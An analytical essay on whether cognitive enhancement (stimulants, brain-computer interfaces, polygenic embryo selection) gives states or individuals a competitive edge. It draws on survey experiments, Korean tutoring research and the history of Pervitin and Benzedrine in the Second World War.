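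A large effect in tired people is easy to misread because the comparison is with other tired people. Suppose a radar crew spots 95 of every 100 warning signs when rested, 70 after a night without sleep, and 85 after a night without sleep but with modafinil (these numbers are invented). With the drug, the tired crew spots 15 more signs, but it still does worse than it would with a night's sleep.

A drug that restores a tired crew can help an army a great deal. It helps most when nobody can replace the people on duty, as on a long flight or during a surprise attack. A rival with more crews doesn't necessarily need the drug, because it can get a better result by letting some of them sleep.

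The benefit also seems to fade. The Repantis review, *Modafinil and methylphenidate for neuroenhancement in healthy individuals* (2010), found that repeated doses of modafinil kept people awake during longer sleep loss but did not stop their performance from getting worse. The drug may also have made them overconfident, which is especially bad in an officer whose performance is declining. These findings are discouraging for projects like DARPA's attempt to keep soldiers sharp for days without sleep.

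### Brain-computer interfaces

Developers have built implanted brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) mainly for patients. *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a white paper by staff at the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, describes American trials in people with paralysis, brainstem stroke or ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves that control movement. In March 2026 China became the first country to approve an implanted BCI for commercial use.

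Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) can let people who can't move control a computer or a prosthetic arm, which is an enormous gain for them. A healthy drone pilot can already use her hands, so an implant would help her only if she flew better with it than with a joystick. Even then, she would give commands better but wouldn't necessarily remember or reason better. Most of what BCIs now do for patients is therefore not cognitive enhancement.

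The hardware is also unreliable. According to NSCEB, many implants tend to fail after the first year, often because the signal degrades or the battery runs down. Only certain hospitals can do the surgery, and each implant serves a specific function. NSCEB predicts a strategic advantage for whichever country leads in BCIs, and mentions soldiers controlling swarms of drones "at the speed of thought". However, it describes this as something countries "could" do, and its paper gives no measured gain in a healthy user's memory, attention or reasoning.

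Wearable devices don't require surgery, so they are much easier to test on healthy people. Headsets that record brain activity get a weaker signal than implants because they read it through the skull. Headsets that stimulate the brain might improve thinking more directly, but trials of weak electrical stimulation in healthy people have mostly found small and inconsistent effects. As of 2026, a state has no good evidence that a rival's BCI programme would make the rival's staff cleverer, although it might reasonably want to follow the rival's trials.

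### The gain from choosing an embryo

No one has raised a generation of embryos selected for intelligence, so researchers have to estimate the gain from how polygenic scores vary within families.

Suppose a polygenic score explains a share *R*² of the variance in IQ among unrelated people. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so the IQs it predicts have a standard deviation of 15√*R*². One couple's embryos differ less because they all inherit from the same two parents. Under a simple model in which people choose partners without regard to IQ, the score's variance among siblings is half its variance among unrelated people. The predicted IQs of a couple's embryos therefore have a standard deviation of 15√(*R*²/2).

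If the parents implant the embryo with the highest score, the child's expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

gain = *e*(*n*) × 15 × √(*R*²/2).

Here *n* is the number of embryos, and *e*(*n*) is the average of the largest of *n* random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This average is about 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. With ten embryos and a score that explains 10% of the variation, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about 5.2 IQ points.

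| Variation explained (*R*²) | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 20% | 5.5 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Extra embryos soon stop helping much. Choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten raises the gain by less than two thirds, and a typical IVF cycle produces only about five that are fit to use. Better scores help more, but their accuracy has to quadruple to double the gain.

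The formula also explains most of a disagreement in the literature. Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that the best of ten embryos would gain about 11.5 points, the figure in the bottom row. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) put the gain at about 3 points, using a score available at the time that explained 4.3% of the variation. The paper points out that Shulman and Bostrom had assumed a score that captured the entire genetic contribution to intelligence. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* assumed that common genetic variants explain about a third of the variation and got an upper limit of 9 points. All three estimates fit the formula, so the disagreement is mainly about how good the scores are or could become.

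Karavani and colleagues also checked the theory against simulated and real families. For IQ, they randomly paired genomes from a study of 919 young Greek men and simulated embryos for 500 of these imaginary couples. The average gain was close to what the theory predicted, but gains for individual couples ranged from about 1 to 7 points. For height, which scores predict much better, they used 28 real families with about ten grown children each. The highest-scoring child was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family average in five.

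The uncertainty for a single child is therefore very large. In one optimistic example, Karavani and colleagues assumed that a score explained 15% of the variation in IQ and that the score and the parents' own IQs together captured all the genetic influence. A child of average parents, chosen from ten embryos, would have an expected IQ of 106, but with a 95% range of 88 to 125 and about a one in four chance of being below average. The good and bad luck would roughly cancel out if a government selected tens of thousands of children, but not if it hoped to produce a handful of brilliant codebreakers.

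In practice, parents would probably gain less than the formula suggests. Some embryos fail to implant, and older mothers have fewer to choose from. Parents may also care about things besides intelligence. If they weight four unrelated traits equally, the expected gain in each halves, so 5.2 points becomes 2.6.

### How accurate the scores are

The scores have improved since 2019. A widely used intelligence score, based on data from about 270,000 people, predicts about 5% of the variation in adult intelligence, according to *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores*. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) cites scores that explained up to 11% of the variation in cognitive abilities. King's College London's *Charting child development using adult polygenic scores* describes research that followed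 more than 10,000 people from about age 2 to age 26, in which a combined score explained about 12% by early adulthood. The 10% in the worked example is therefore realistic for unrelated people.

However, parents choosing an embryo are comparing siblings, and the score tends to predict less well among siblings. A score can predict intelligence partly because it picks up family circumstances. If people with certain variants tend to have well-educated parents, the score will predict that those people do well, even if the variants have no effect. This information helps distinguish between families, but not between two embryos who would grow up in the same home. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence cognitive abilities*, from the same 2025 research, reports that cognitive and educational traits show the strongest signs of this problem.

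Emily Merchant reports in a UC Davis article that the latest genetic score for years of education explains about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. If genetic scores for intelligence lost as much accuracy, the gain of 5.2 points from choosing among ten embryos would shrink to roughly 3. The loss may be smaller for intelligence than for education, in which case the gain would fall between 3 and 5.2 points.

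*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical blog post, uses a large study of siblings to estimate that common variants could explain at most 14% of the variation in IQ within families, however much data researchers collect. At that limit, selecting from ten embryos would give a gain of about 6 points. The post compares this gain with the typical difference of 8 points between one person's scores on two tests taken a month apart. The comparison should temper parents' expectations, but it matters less to a government because such errors average out over thousands of children.

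The ceiling may not be permanent. It applies to scores built from common genetic variants, and an imprecise IQ test would make it look lower than it is, because genes can't predict random test errors. Karavani and colleagues cite a family study that attributed more than half of the variation in cognitive ability to rare variants that current studies don't capture. Karavani and colleagues expected the gain from selecting among ten embryos to reach about 7 IQ points once studies included around ten million people.

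A state's advantage would also depend on its population's ancestry. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by members of the Karavani team, warns that genetic scores for IQ work considerably worse outside European populations. Martschenko and Trejo, in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, attribute this to the data researchers used to build the scores. To get the same results as in Europe, a government in Asia or Africa would first have to collect genetic data and test results from a very large number of its own citizens.

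### What a country would gain

Suppose that 5% of a country's births came from embryos selected in this way, each chosen from ten, and that the score were no less accurate when comparing siblings. The average IQ of the children born each year would rise by 0.05 × 5.2 points, or about a quarter of a point.

With forty-year careers, the workforce as a whole would not gain the full quarter of a point until about sixty years after the programme began. Average IQ scores in many rich countries rose by around three points a decade for much of the twentieth century without embryo selection. The programme's full effect would be smaller than one year of that rise, which psychologists call the Flynn effect.

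A state could gain more by using embryo selection for more births. If every birth came from the best of ten embryos, the average would rise by the full 5.2 points, but every prospective mother would have to go through IVF. Few governments could persuade people to do that, and one that tried to compel them would struggle to hide it from its rivals.

Selection would have a larger proportional effect at the top of the distribution, even if it raised the average only slightly. In a normal distribution with a mean of 100, about 1,350 people per million have an IQ above 145. Among children whom average parents selected from ten embryos, about 3,450 per million would. If 5% of births were selected, the overall number would rise by 8%, to about 1,455 per million. That might matter to a country that depends on a few thousand exceptional scientists, although its rivals would read much of what those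 scientists published.

### From ability to national power

Shulman and Bostrom call human capital "a key determinant of personal and national outcomes" in the abstract of their paper, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reproduced in *New Paper*. This is plausible, but human capital includes health and schooling as well as intelligence, and the statement doesn't specify how much a country would gain from an extra point of average IQ.

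In 2012, Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann compared economic growth in 50 countries between 1960 and 2000 with results from international mathematics and science tests. Countries whose students scored one standard deviation higher grew about two percentage points a year faster, after allowing for initial wealth and years of schooling. The quarter-point IQ gain from 5% selection is less than a fiftieth of a standard deviation. If intelligence has the same effect as test scores, and the whole relationship is causal, that gain would eventually add about 0.03 percentage points to annual growth.

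Over several decades, that gain could still repay the cost of the programme in a large economy. But a rival would hardly notice it from one year to the next, and a recession or a change in tax policy could easily outweigh it. The gain also comes from economic growth, which a country would want whether or not its rivals were growing too. A government therefore has reason to consider embryo selection but little reason to fear a neighbour that has adopted it.

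Some writers make much stronger claims with national IQ data. In *IQ and the Wealth of Nations* (2002), Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen argued that differences in average intelligence explain much of the difference in income between countries. They had test results for 81 countries and estimated the averages for another 104, mostly from those of neighbouring countries. Some of the test results came from small or unrepresentative groups. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues later reviewed the studies from sub-Saharan Africa and found an average IQ of around 80 by British standards, whereas Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70. They also questioned whether the tests measured the same thing in people with little formal schooling.

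Defenders of the data point out that national IQ averages correlate well with international school tests, so they can't be pure noise. But this correlation doesn't show that higher scores make countries richer. Rich countries have better schools, better nutrition and less childhood disease, all of which raise test scores. The averages have also changed so much within a few generations, a trend known as the Flynn effect, that it is hard to see them as a fixed cause of a country's wealth. Any prediction from these data of how much power a state would gain from embryo selection would rely on doubtful averages and a relationship that probably runs in both directions.

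The link between average intelligence and military power is even less direct. Military power depends on population, industry, geography, allies and the quality of a few decisions. None of the studies above measures how a small change in ability would affect the outcome of a war or a crisis.

A state can already choose its codebreakers, weapons designers and senior officers from its whole population. A country with ten million working-age adults has about 13,500 with an IQ above 145, at least 45 points above average. A government that wants better codebreakers would gain far more by finding and hiring some of these people than by adding 5 points to a child who won't start work for twenty years. This weakens the strategist's best reply, which is that averages matter little because a few people in key posts make the important decisions, and a state could enhance a few hundred of them at very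 little cost.

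## Do people enhance because others do?

A gain too small to shift the balance between two countries can still decide which of two applicants gets a university place. Enhancement might therefore spread among competing students, workers and parents, whatever their governments do. This depends largely on whether one person's gain is another's loss.

### Exams and research teams

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 equally good candidates sit an exam for 20 places, so each has a 20% chance. A place is worth 100 to a candidate, and a drug's price and side effects together amount to a loss of 5. If one candidate alone takes the drug, her chance rises to 30%, which is worth 10 to her, so she comes out 5 ahead. If everyone else takes it and she doesn't, her chance falls to 10%. Taking it would restore her chance to 20%, so she would again be 5 better off. All 100 candidates therefore take the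 drug, each still has a 20% chance, and together they are 500 worse off than if nobody had taken it.

Suppose ten researchers are looking for a discovery that would be worth 100 to each of them. Every researcher who takes the drug raises the team's chance of success by one percentage point, which is worth 1 to each member. The taker loses 5 by taking the drug and gains only 1, so if she thinks only of herself, she won't take it. But if all ten took it, each would gain 10 and lose 5, and people outside the team would benefit too.

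People therefore enhance too much when they are competing for rank, and too little when others share the benefits. Most work involves both competition and shared benefits. For example, a medical student who uses enhancement to win a place at a good hospital over a rival may also treat her patients better.

The economist Robert Frank has written most about the exam side of this. In *The Darwin Economy* (2011), he gives the example of bull elk, whose large antlers help them win fights over mates but make it harder to escape from wolves among trees. If every bull's antlers shrank by half, the same bulls would win and all would be safer. Frank thinks much human spending follows this pattern, and he would tax it. Better information wouldn't help the exam candidates, because each is already choosing sensibly.

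The philosopher Allen Buchanan objects to treating enhancement mainly as a contest. In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), he points to literacy and numeracy, which extended what minds could do and made whole societies more productive. Someone who can read also gains when others learn to, because there is more to read and more people to write to. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg argue similarly in *Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) that better thinking is useful to the thinker however she compares with others, and that it helps others when she solves a problem they share.

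Frank could accept all of this and still expect waste, because a candidate deciding whether to take a pill ignores the rival she will displace. Buchanan could reply that she also ignores the patients she will one day treat. Ignoring the rival leads to too much use and ignoring the patients leads to too little, and which matters more depends on the job and the drug. Most of these drugs barely work in rested people, so their effects on rivals and patients are small, and the side effects may outweigh them.

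Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, raises a problem that shared benefits don't solve. In *Yesterday's Child* (2019), he argues that if gene editing keeps improving, each year's enhanced children will soon be outdated, like last year's phones, and parents can't upgrade their children. A woman of 25 might benefit from what people with better edits invent and still lose every job to those people.

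How serious this is depends on how fast the technology improves. Embryo selection would improve slowly. If one child is chosen from ten embryos using a score that explains 10% of the variation in IQ, and a later child is chosen from ten using a score that explains 20%, the formula in the previous section puts the first child about 2 points behind on average. Siblings commonly differ by far more than that. Sparrow's worry would be serious only with a much more powerful technology, and gene editing for intelligence might eventually be one.

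### How many people use the drugs

The largest international comparison comes from the Global Drug Survey, an anonymous online questionnaire. Scientific American's *Use of “Smart Drugs” on the Rise* reports that 14% of respondents in 2017 had used stimulants to improve their mental performance in the past year, up from 5% in 2015. Use rose in all 15 countries. It went from 20% to nearly 30% in the United States, from 5% to 23% in the United Kingdom and from 3% to 16% in France.

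There are good reasons to doubt these rapid increases, which would fit an arms race. The survey's respondents are volunteers who are more interested in drugs than most people, and their number fell from 79,640 in 2015 to 29,758 in 2017, so the mix may have changed. The figures also include illegal stimulants such as cocaine. Larissa Maier, who led the study, thinks the results are robust because studies of the general population give similar rates.

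Several European studies give much lower estimates. In *Use of Neuroenhancement Drugs*, about 3% of 5,967 young Swiss men had used any of six types of drug for enhancement in the past year. *Robust Resilience and Substantial Interest* (Singh, Bard and Jackson, 2014) surveyed 877 students in the UK and Ireland. Fewer than 10% had ever used modafinil, methylphenidate or Adderall to study, and a substantial majority didn't know about the practice or weren't interested in it. *The Use of Prescription Drugs and Drugs of Abuse for Neuroenhancement*, a review of the European evidence, concludes that the practice is "not widespread".

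Estimates of how many students use enhancers vary partly because studies define enhancers differently. Across the studies cited in *Professionals' attitudes towards the use of cognitive enhancers in academic settings*, the share of students who had ever used one ranges from 1.2% to 34%. In *Using Caffeine Pills for Performance Enhancement*, Brand and Koch (2016) cite estimates for German students of about 5% for prescription and illegal drugs, but 20% in a study that also counted caffeine tablets.

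There is much less evidence about workers, as Dietz, Soyka and Franke (2016) point out in *Pharmacological Neuroenhancement in the Field of Economics*. The German health insurer DAK surveyed about 5,000 employees for its 2015 health report. It found that 6.7% had at some time taken prescription drugs without medical need to improve their performance or mood, up from 4.7% six years earlier. A study that Brand and Koch cite found a figure of only 1% among German university teachers, although academics compete hard for jobs and grants.

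By these numbers, only a minority of people use drugs for enhancement, though that minority may be fairly large in the United States. Part of the recent growth may simply be due to greater supply. The Global Drug Survey researchers suggest that stimulants are becoming easier to get because American-style treatment for attention-deficit disorder is spreading, and 48% of users got theirs from friends.

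Users give mixed accounts of their motives. In one German study that Brand and Koch describe, the main motives included fear of being at a disadvantage, better concentration and coping with stress. In other research they cite, most students said they wanted to maintain their performance rather than raise it. The English users interviewed for *It Was Me on a Good Day* said that most of their peers took nothing. They believed these peers were better organised and didn't need to, so they were trying to catch up with people who weren't enhanced.

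### What happens when classmates use a drug

Surveys of users can't separate the influence of friends from the tendency of similar people to become friends. An experiment can isolate the effect of social influence by randomly varying what people believe about whether others enhance.

*Impact of Contextual Factors and Substance Characteristics on Perspectives toward Cognitive Enhancement* (Sattler, Forlini and colleagues, 2013) reports a study of 1,742 students at four German universities. Each participant read one of 972 versions of a short description of a student with an important exam coming up. The versions differed in the type of drug, its side effects, the student's grades, the exam rules and the share of fellow students who used such drugs. Participants then rated how likely they would be to take the drug in that student's place, from 0 ("under no circumstances") to 9 ("in every case").

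Average willingness was 25% higher when half of the fellow students used such drugs than when none did, and 55% higher when all of them did. But 62.7% of participants chose 0, so average willingness was low and the absolute increases were small. Sattler and colleagues predicted a willingness of only 3.6 out of 9 even in the most tempting scenario: an over-the-counter drug with rare and mild side effects, no rule against it, a student in the bottom 5% and a class in which everybody else took it.

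In a second experiment, Sattler, Mehlkop and colleagues (2014) asked 2,877 German students about a memory pill (*Evaluating the drivers of and obstacles to the willingness to use cognitive enhancement drugs*). Willingness to take it rose by 29% if half of a student's friends and acquaintances used such pills, and by 32% if all of them did. The average rating was about 1.1 out of 9, so these increases were roughly a third of a point. Willingness rose by about as much if the pill tripled the amount a student could memorise instead of adding 5%. No existing drug comes close to tripling it. Nearly two thirds of the students refused outright, and those with strong moral objections to such drugs were much less willing to take the pill.

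Both experiments found that people are more willing to take a drug when others take it, but this doesn't by itself show that they fear falling behind. As the 2013 paper points out, a student may also conclude from other people's use that a drug is safe, or that taking it isn't wrong. Someone who takes it for these reasons isn't responding to competition. The second experiment found an effect even though it asked about friends and acquaintances, who may not be rivals. A better test would vary whether the exam has a fixed number of places. If fear of falling behind explains the effect, it should be much stronger when the number is fixed.

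Telling people how many others use a drug does not always have a simple effect. Brand and Koch told some of their 231 participants that more than half of German students took caffeine pills to study, told others that 5% did, and gave a control group no figure. In both groups that received a figure, students' attitudes to such pills became 40–45% less predictive of their willingness to take one. Brand and Koch suggest that a surprising figure leads people to question their attitudes and might even deter some of them from taking the pills.

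When asked, few people say they would follow others in taking enhancers. Sattler and colleagues cite a study by Franke and colleagues in which 7.5% of respondents would take stimulants if their friends did, and 5.7% would do so if an employer recommended it. Yet in work by the same group, eight in ten students would take an enhancer that caused no lasting harm or addiction. Concerns about safety seem to deter far more people than competition could persuade. If a drug were safe and effective, it might spread quickly even without competition.

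McIntosh expected competition between individuals, and between states, to defeat regulation. The 2013 experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Students' willingness to take the drug fell by 29% when the university's exam rules forbade it, even though the rules carried no penalty. Adding the penalty of failing the exam made no clear further difference. However, the students were responding to a hypothetical situation, and they might behave differently with a real exam the next morning.

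### Parents choosing embryos

Companies that sell embryo selection openly appeal to parents' desire for their children to rank above others. Martschenko and Trejo quote Steve Hsu, a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, who thinks parents will be interested in a child with "a three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT". MIT won't add places just because more parents select embryos, so the competition is the same as in the exam case.

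In a survey published in *Science*, Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) asked 6,823 Americans in January 2022 how they would respond to a service that raised a child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%. The researchers randomly assigned each person to consider one of three services: embryo selection by polygenic score, gene editing or a preparation course for the SAT, a college admissions test. Participants had to assume that the service was free and, for the two genetic services, that it was safe and that they were already using IVF.

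On average, respondents put their likelihood of using embryo selection at 43%, gene editing at 34% and the course at 69%. Respondents with a degree were more inclined to use embryo selection than those without (48% against 40%), and those under 35 were more inclined than the sample as a whole. About 58% had no moral objection to embryo selection. Far fewer people would actually use it, because an IVF cycle costs tens of thousands of dollars in the United States.

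In a second experiment within the survey, Meyer and colleagues told half of the participants that one in ten people in their situation used the service, and told the others that nine in ten did. Hearing the higher figure raised willingness by 5 percentage points for embryo selection and by 4 for each of the other two services.

This effect is real but small. Raising the share of users by 80 percentage points raised willingness by 5 points. If people behaved as they answered and the effect were proportional, every sixteen new users would lead one more person to enhance. Counting the people who then followed that person, imitation would increase use by about 7%. In a race where each user compels another to follow, every new user would have to draw in close to one more.

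Meyer and colleagues warn against dismissing embryo selection as a fringe practice, and their figures support this warning. But the main reason to expect wide use is that many people want the service even when hardly anyone else uses it. Other people's choices mattered about as much for the SAT course, which suggests that the effect is not specific to genetics.

### Tutoring in South Korea

Hypothetical questions may understate the pressure parents feel when their neighbours actually spend money on their children. Private tutoring in South Korea offers a way to measure that pressure. Parents buy tutoring to improve their children's learning, and places at the best universities are limited, although tutoring is not a drug or an implant.

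About three quarters of Korean schoolchildren get private tuition, many of them at *hagwons*, private institutes that teach in the evenings, sometimes until midnight. Families spend an average of 9.2% of their income per child on education, according to the 2023 manuscript by Kim, Tertilt and Yum. The poorest fifth of families spend 8.4% of their income on private tuition, compared with 5.1% for the richest fifth.

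*Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea* (Kim, Tertilt and Yum, 2024) explains the country's low fertility with a model in which parents care how their children's education compares with that of other children. When one family spends more on education, every other child's relative standing falls, so other parents spend more too. This makes children more expensive, and couples have fewer of them. The model implies that Korean fertility would be 28% higher without these comparisons.

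The researchers used curfews to estimate how strongly families respond to one another. Korean provinces made hagwons close at 10 p.m., 11 p.m. or midnight, and several tightened their rules between 2011 and 2013. Only about 15% of students stayed until 10 p.m. or later, and they came disproportionately from richer families, so a curfew directly cut rich families' spending. If poorer families then spent less too, they were probably responding to the rich.

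Mahler, Tertilt and Yum (2025) report in *Policy Concerns in an Era of Low Fertility* that when the top 15% of households change their spending on private education by 10%, the lower half change theirs by about 0.5 percentage points of household expenditure. The lower half spend only about 6% of household expenditure on private education, so their spending changes by about 8%, nearly matching the change at the top. A blog post, *Fertility is a collective action problem. Can it be tackled with taxation?*, nevertheless calls the half-point change "relatively small".

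But the estimate is much less certain than it looks. In the paper's online appendix, the effect of a 10% change is about 0.65 points, with a standard error of 0.14. When the researchers allow for nationwide changes in each year, it falls to about 0.49 points, with a standard error of 0.38, which is compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one. The 28% figure also depends on the model. It was 15% in an April 2022 draft. In that version, a tax on education spending lowered fertility, but in the later one it raises fertility.

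Other evidence makes some effect likely. Studies in Korea and China cited in the appendix used random assignment to school classes and also found that parents invest more when other parents do. Mahler and colleagues describe research by Rossi and Xiao on China's birth quotas of the 1970s, under which families had fewer children and educated them better. Ethnic minorities were exempt, but their children's education also improved where they competed for jobs with the better-educated children. This improvement is harder to explain as imitation, because it depended on competition for jobs.

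The Korean research therefore supports Frank, but it also partly supports Buchanan. In the model, the best policy for today's parents is a 22% tax on education spending combined with a child allowance. This policy would cut education spending by 39%, and later generations would be worse off because they would have learned less. The model assumes that tutoring teaches children something. If tutoring mainly helps them outrank one another in exams, Korea could give up much of it and lose little.

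Even in this contest, some families don't take part. In a given year, about 40% of the poorest fifth of families spent nothing on private education, compared with 11% of the richest fifth. Many of the families who spent nothing presumably couldn't afford to, so they may still have felt pressure to take part.

Total spending can also fall. It rose from 23.4 trillion won in 2021 to 29.2 trillion in 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily, then dropped to 27.5 trillion in 2025, while participation fell from 80.0% to 75.7%. The education ministry credited its own policies, but the main teachers' federation thought stagnant incomes had pushed families to their financial limit (The Financial News, 2026).

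Governments have struggled to stop this competition through regulation. According to the same blog post, tutors in China kept teaching in secret after a ban, some disguising their classes as housekeeping, and one mother in Shanghai paid twice as much as before. *Regulating private tutoring consumption in Korea* describes the hagwon curfew as a failure too, and warns that a stricter one could make opportunities less equal.

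Tutoring is probably the best guide to how parents would treat a safe, legal and respectable enhancement. Today's drugs and embryo tests are far from meeting those conditions.

### When pressure becomes coercion

If half a class takes Ritalin before an exam, a student who refuses may get a worse grade. Whether her classmates have coerced her depends on how coercion is defined. In *Coercion* (1987), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argues that a person is coerced only if someone threatens to make her worse off than she has a right to be and she has no reasonable alternative to giving in.

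By this standard, indirect pressure usually isn't coercion. The classmates have made the exam harder for her, but they haven't threatened anyone, and they could have had the same effect by studying every weekend. An employer who says "take modafinil or lose your job" is coercing the employee, at least if the employee can't easily find another job. A bonus for taking the drug is an offer, which employees can turn down and be no worse off than before.

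The hardest case is an employer who doesn't order or threaten anyone into taking stimulants but sets targets that only people on stimulants can meet. The employer chose those targets and could lower them, whereas nobody chose the pressure that comes from thousands of separate students, and nobody can lower it alone. It therefore makes sense to hold the employer responsible, whether or not this counts as "coercion".

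Exaggerated reports of an enhancement race could also create some of the pressure to enhance. The 2013 paper by Sattler and colleagues cites focus groups in which students, parents and health professionals discussed press reports of widespread drug use. Participants saw the trend as inescapable and coercive, although most students in the surveys above had never used the drugs.

The 100 exam candidates all end up worse off, which is reason enough for a government to make a rule against the drug, even though nobody coerced them. But competition *forces* people to enhance only if they would lose something they can't reasonably give up by refusing. Most students refuse now, and they still pass their exams and graduate.

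### Soldiers

We can infer little about soldiers from evidence that civilians mostly resist pressure to enhance, because a soldier can't ignore an order the way a student can ignore her classmates. If a soldier declines to enhance, the armed forces can also remove him from duty, hold back a promotion or send a comrade in his place.

The best-documented rules are those of the US Air Force, which has issued dextroamphetamine to pilots on long missions as "go pills". American regulators haven't approved the drug for keeping healthy people awake. Under a 1998 law, only the president can waive a service member's right to refuse a drug that the military gives for an unapproved use in a particular operation. Pilots have therefore signed a consent form stating that taking the pills is voluntary. The form used in the early 2000s added that if a pilot declined the pills when they seemed necessary,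 the commander could, on a flight surgeon's advice, find him unfit to fly the mission.

This clause became notorious after April 2002, when two American F-16 pilots bombed Canadian soldiers training near Kandahar and killed four of them. The pilots' lawyers argued that the Air Force had pressed them to take amphetamines and that the drugs may have impaired their judgement. The Air Force denied that the drugs played any part.

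The clause is a borderline case by Wertheimer's standard. No pilot has a right to fly a particular mission, and a commander shouldn't send up someone who is likely to fall asleep. If refusing only means a night's rest, the pilot's choice is fairly free. But pilots build careers on flying, and another crew would have to take the risk in his place. How free his choice is depends largely on whether refusing has consequences for him later, which a consent form can't settle.

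The legal protection is also limited to unapproved uses. American forces have ordered soldiers to take approved vaccines and punished some who refused. If regulators approved a drug for keeping healthy people alert, commanders could probably order soldiers to take it too, unless the services chose to keep it voluntary.

Emonson and Vanderbeek (1995) surveyed 464 Air Force pilots about their use of amphetamines in the 1991 Gulf War. During the fighting, 57% took the pills at least once, a far higher share than in any of the student surveys above. The rate ranged from 3% in one unit to 96% in another and was higher in units that flew long combat patrols. Exhaustion probably explains much of this difference, although commanders and squadron customs may have differed too, and all of these pressures came from the pilots' own side.

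## Did armies copy each other's stimulants in the Second World War?

Pilots can also come under pressure to take stimulants if commanders issue them because the enemy does. The Second World War is the best-documented test of this. Germany gave methamphetamine to its troops on a huge scale in 1940, Britain found out within months, and British officials wrote extensively about what they thought of it. The PBS documentary *World War Speed* credits amphetamines with starting "the first pharmacological arms race".

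### Pervitin

The German company Temmler began selling methamphetamine under the name Pervitin in 1938. That September, researchers at a military academy in Berlin were testing stimulants on students. One experiment compared amphetamine with caffeine and a placebo, according to *How Realistic Are the Scientific Assumptions of the Neuroenhancement Debate?* Racine's *Blood, Meth, and Tears* (2019) reports that Otto Ranke, who worked at the academy, concluded that Pervitin was useful for keeping people awake. But students soon began taking high doses before exams, with poor results, according to *The Doctor Who Made Addicts of the Nazis*, Literary Hub's extract from a popular history by Norman Ohler.

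German forces consumed 35 million three-milligram tablets between April and June 1940, while overrunning France and the Low Countries, according to Durham in *Benzedrine Sulphate used in War Operations*. *Central nervous system stimulants in recreational and medical use*, a medical review, gives a similar number for tablets issued by 1941. "Issued" is safer than "consumed" because nobody counted how many tablets the soldiers swallowed. Shared equally among the roughly three million Germans who fought in the west, 35 million tablets would be about twelve each, enough for several sleepless nights but not for months of constant use. Ohler argues that the drug made the victory in France possible. Psychiatric Times' *What do we know about the health and drug consumption habits* reports that academic historians have been much more critical, and that one accused him of sensationalism.

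*How Nazi Germany pioneered the use of performance enhancing drugs in WWII* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2019) gives the popular version of what happened next, in which British agents found Pervitin in a crashed German plane and officials decided to give Allied troops a similar advantage. They chose Benzedrine, a brand of amphetamine, which is a slightly weaker relative of the methamphetamine in Pervitin. The article dates the Royal Air Force's approval to 1941. If this version were right, it would be a clear case of one state copying another.

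### Three years of refusal

However, Pugh (2016), in *The Royal Air Force, Bomber Command and the use of Benzedrine Sulphate*, found from RAF files that the service became interested in stimulants before the war began. On 30 August 1939, two days before Germany invaded Poland, Group Captain Robert Saundby asked the RAF's doctors whether "a harmless stimulant" could keep crews working for abnormally long periods. They suggested Benzedrine, which was already famous in Britain. The *Daily Express* had praised its "magical effects" in 1936, and the government had restricted sales of the tablets in January 1939.

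The doctors also warned that people reacted very differently to the drug. On 28 September 1939 the RAF ordered its medical officers never to issue Benzedrine to pilots on duty, because even small quantities could produce "alarming symptoms" in some of them. The RAF had therefore considered and rejected the drug months before the German army's campaign in France.

News of Pervitin reached London in the summer of 1940 and led the War Cabinet's committees to discuss stimulants for the first time. In September the Chiefs of Staff supported a Medical Research Council report recommending Benzedrine for emergencies only, and the RAF's committee on aircrew health asked for more tests. But nobody rushed to match the Germans. Sir Edward Mellanby, who ran the council and chaired the RAF committee, wrote that month that unless the advantages were very great, "our natural inclination would probably be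 to turn them down".

The ban lasted through the Battle of Britain, the Blitz and the first two years of bombing raids on Germany. In the summer of 1942 Sir Wilfrid Freeman, the vice chief of the air staff, was still defending it to Churchill's office. Bomber crews often flew several times in two or three days, and Freeman thought that giving them Benzedrine without proper rest would "whip the tired horse" and make pilots break down sooner. The RAF approved the drug for operations in November 1942, more than two years after it learned about Pervitin.

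The Royal Navy moved faster, and in September 1941 it became the first British service to approve Benzedrine, though only in "exceptional circumstances" and on ships that carried a doctor. *‘Not … like a rum-ration’* (Pugh, 2017) describes how Mellanby had suggested research on stimulants in a letter to the navy's medical director in November 1940. American forces followed, and by Durham's account the army began supplying packets of six tablets for each soldier in 1943, marines used them at Tarawa that November, and paratroopers took them on D-Day.

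### What the trials found

British researchers tested Benzedrine in laboratories, at simulated high altitude and on people at work. In March 1941 Norman Mackworth, a researcher for the Medical Research Council, brought the drug to Aberdeen and the naval base at Scapa Flow. Ordinary sailors doing heavy physical work got no more done on it and lasted no longer, but most felt better. Officers thought it helped with fatigue, especially during long spells on duty.

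Frederick Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist, reviewed the evidence that May. He concluded that Benzedrine could not raise performance above its normal level but could stop it from falling when people went without sleep. Modern trials of stimulants show a similar difference between rested and tired people. Bartlett also thought most people who took Benzedrine would try harder. He advised a limit of 10 milligrams in twelve hours, at most once a week, with a trial dose beforehand and rest afterwards.

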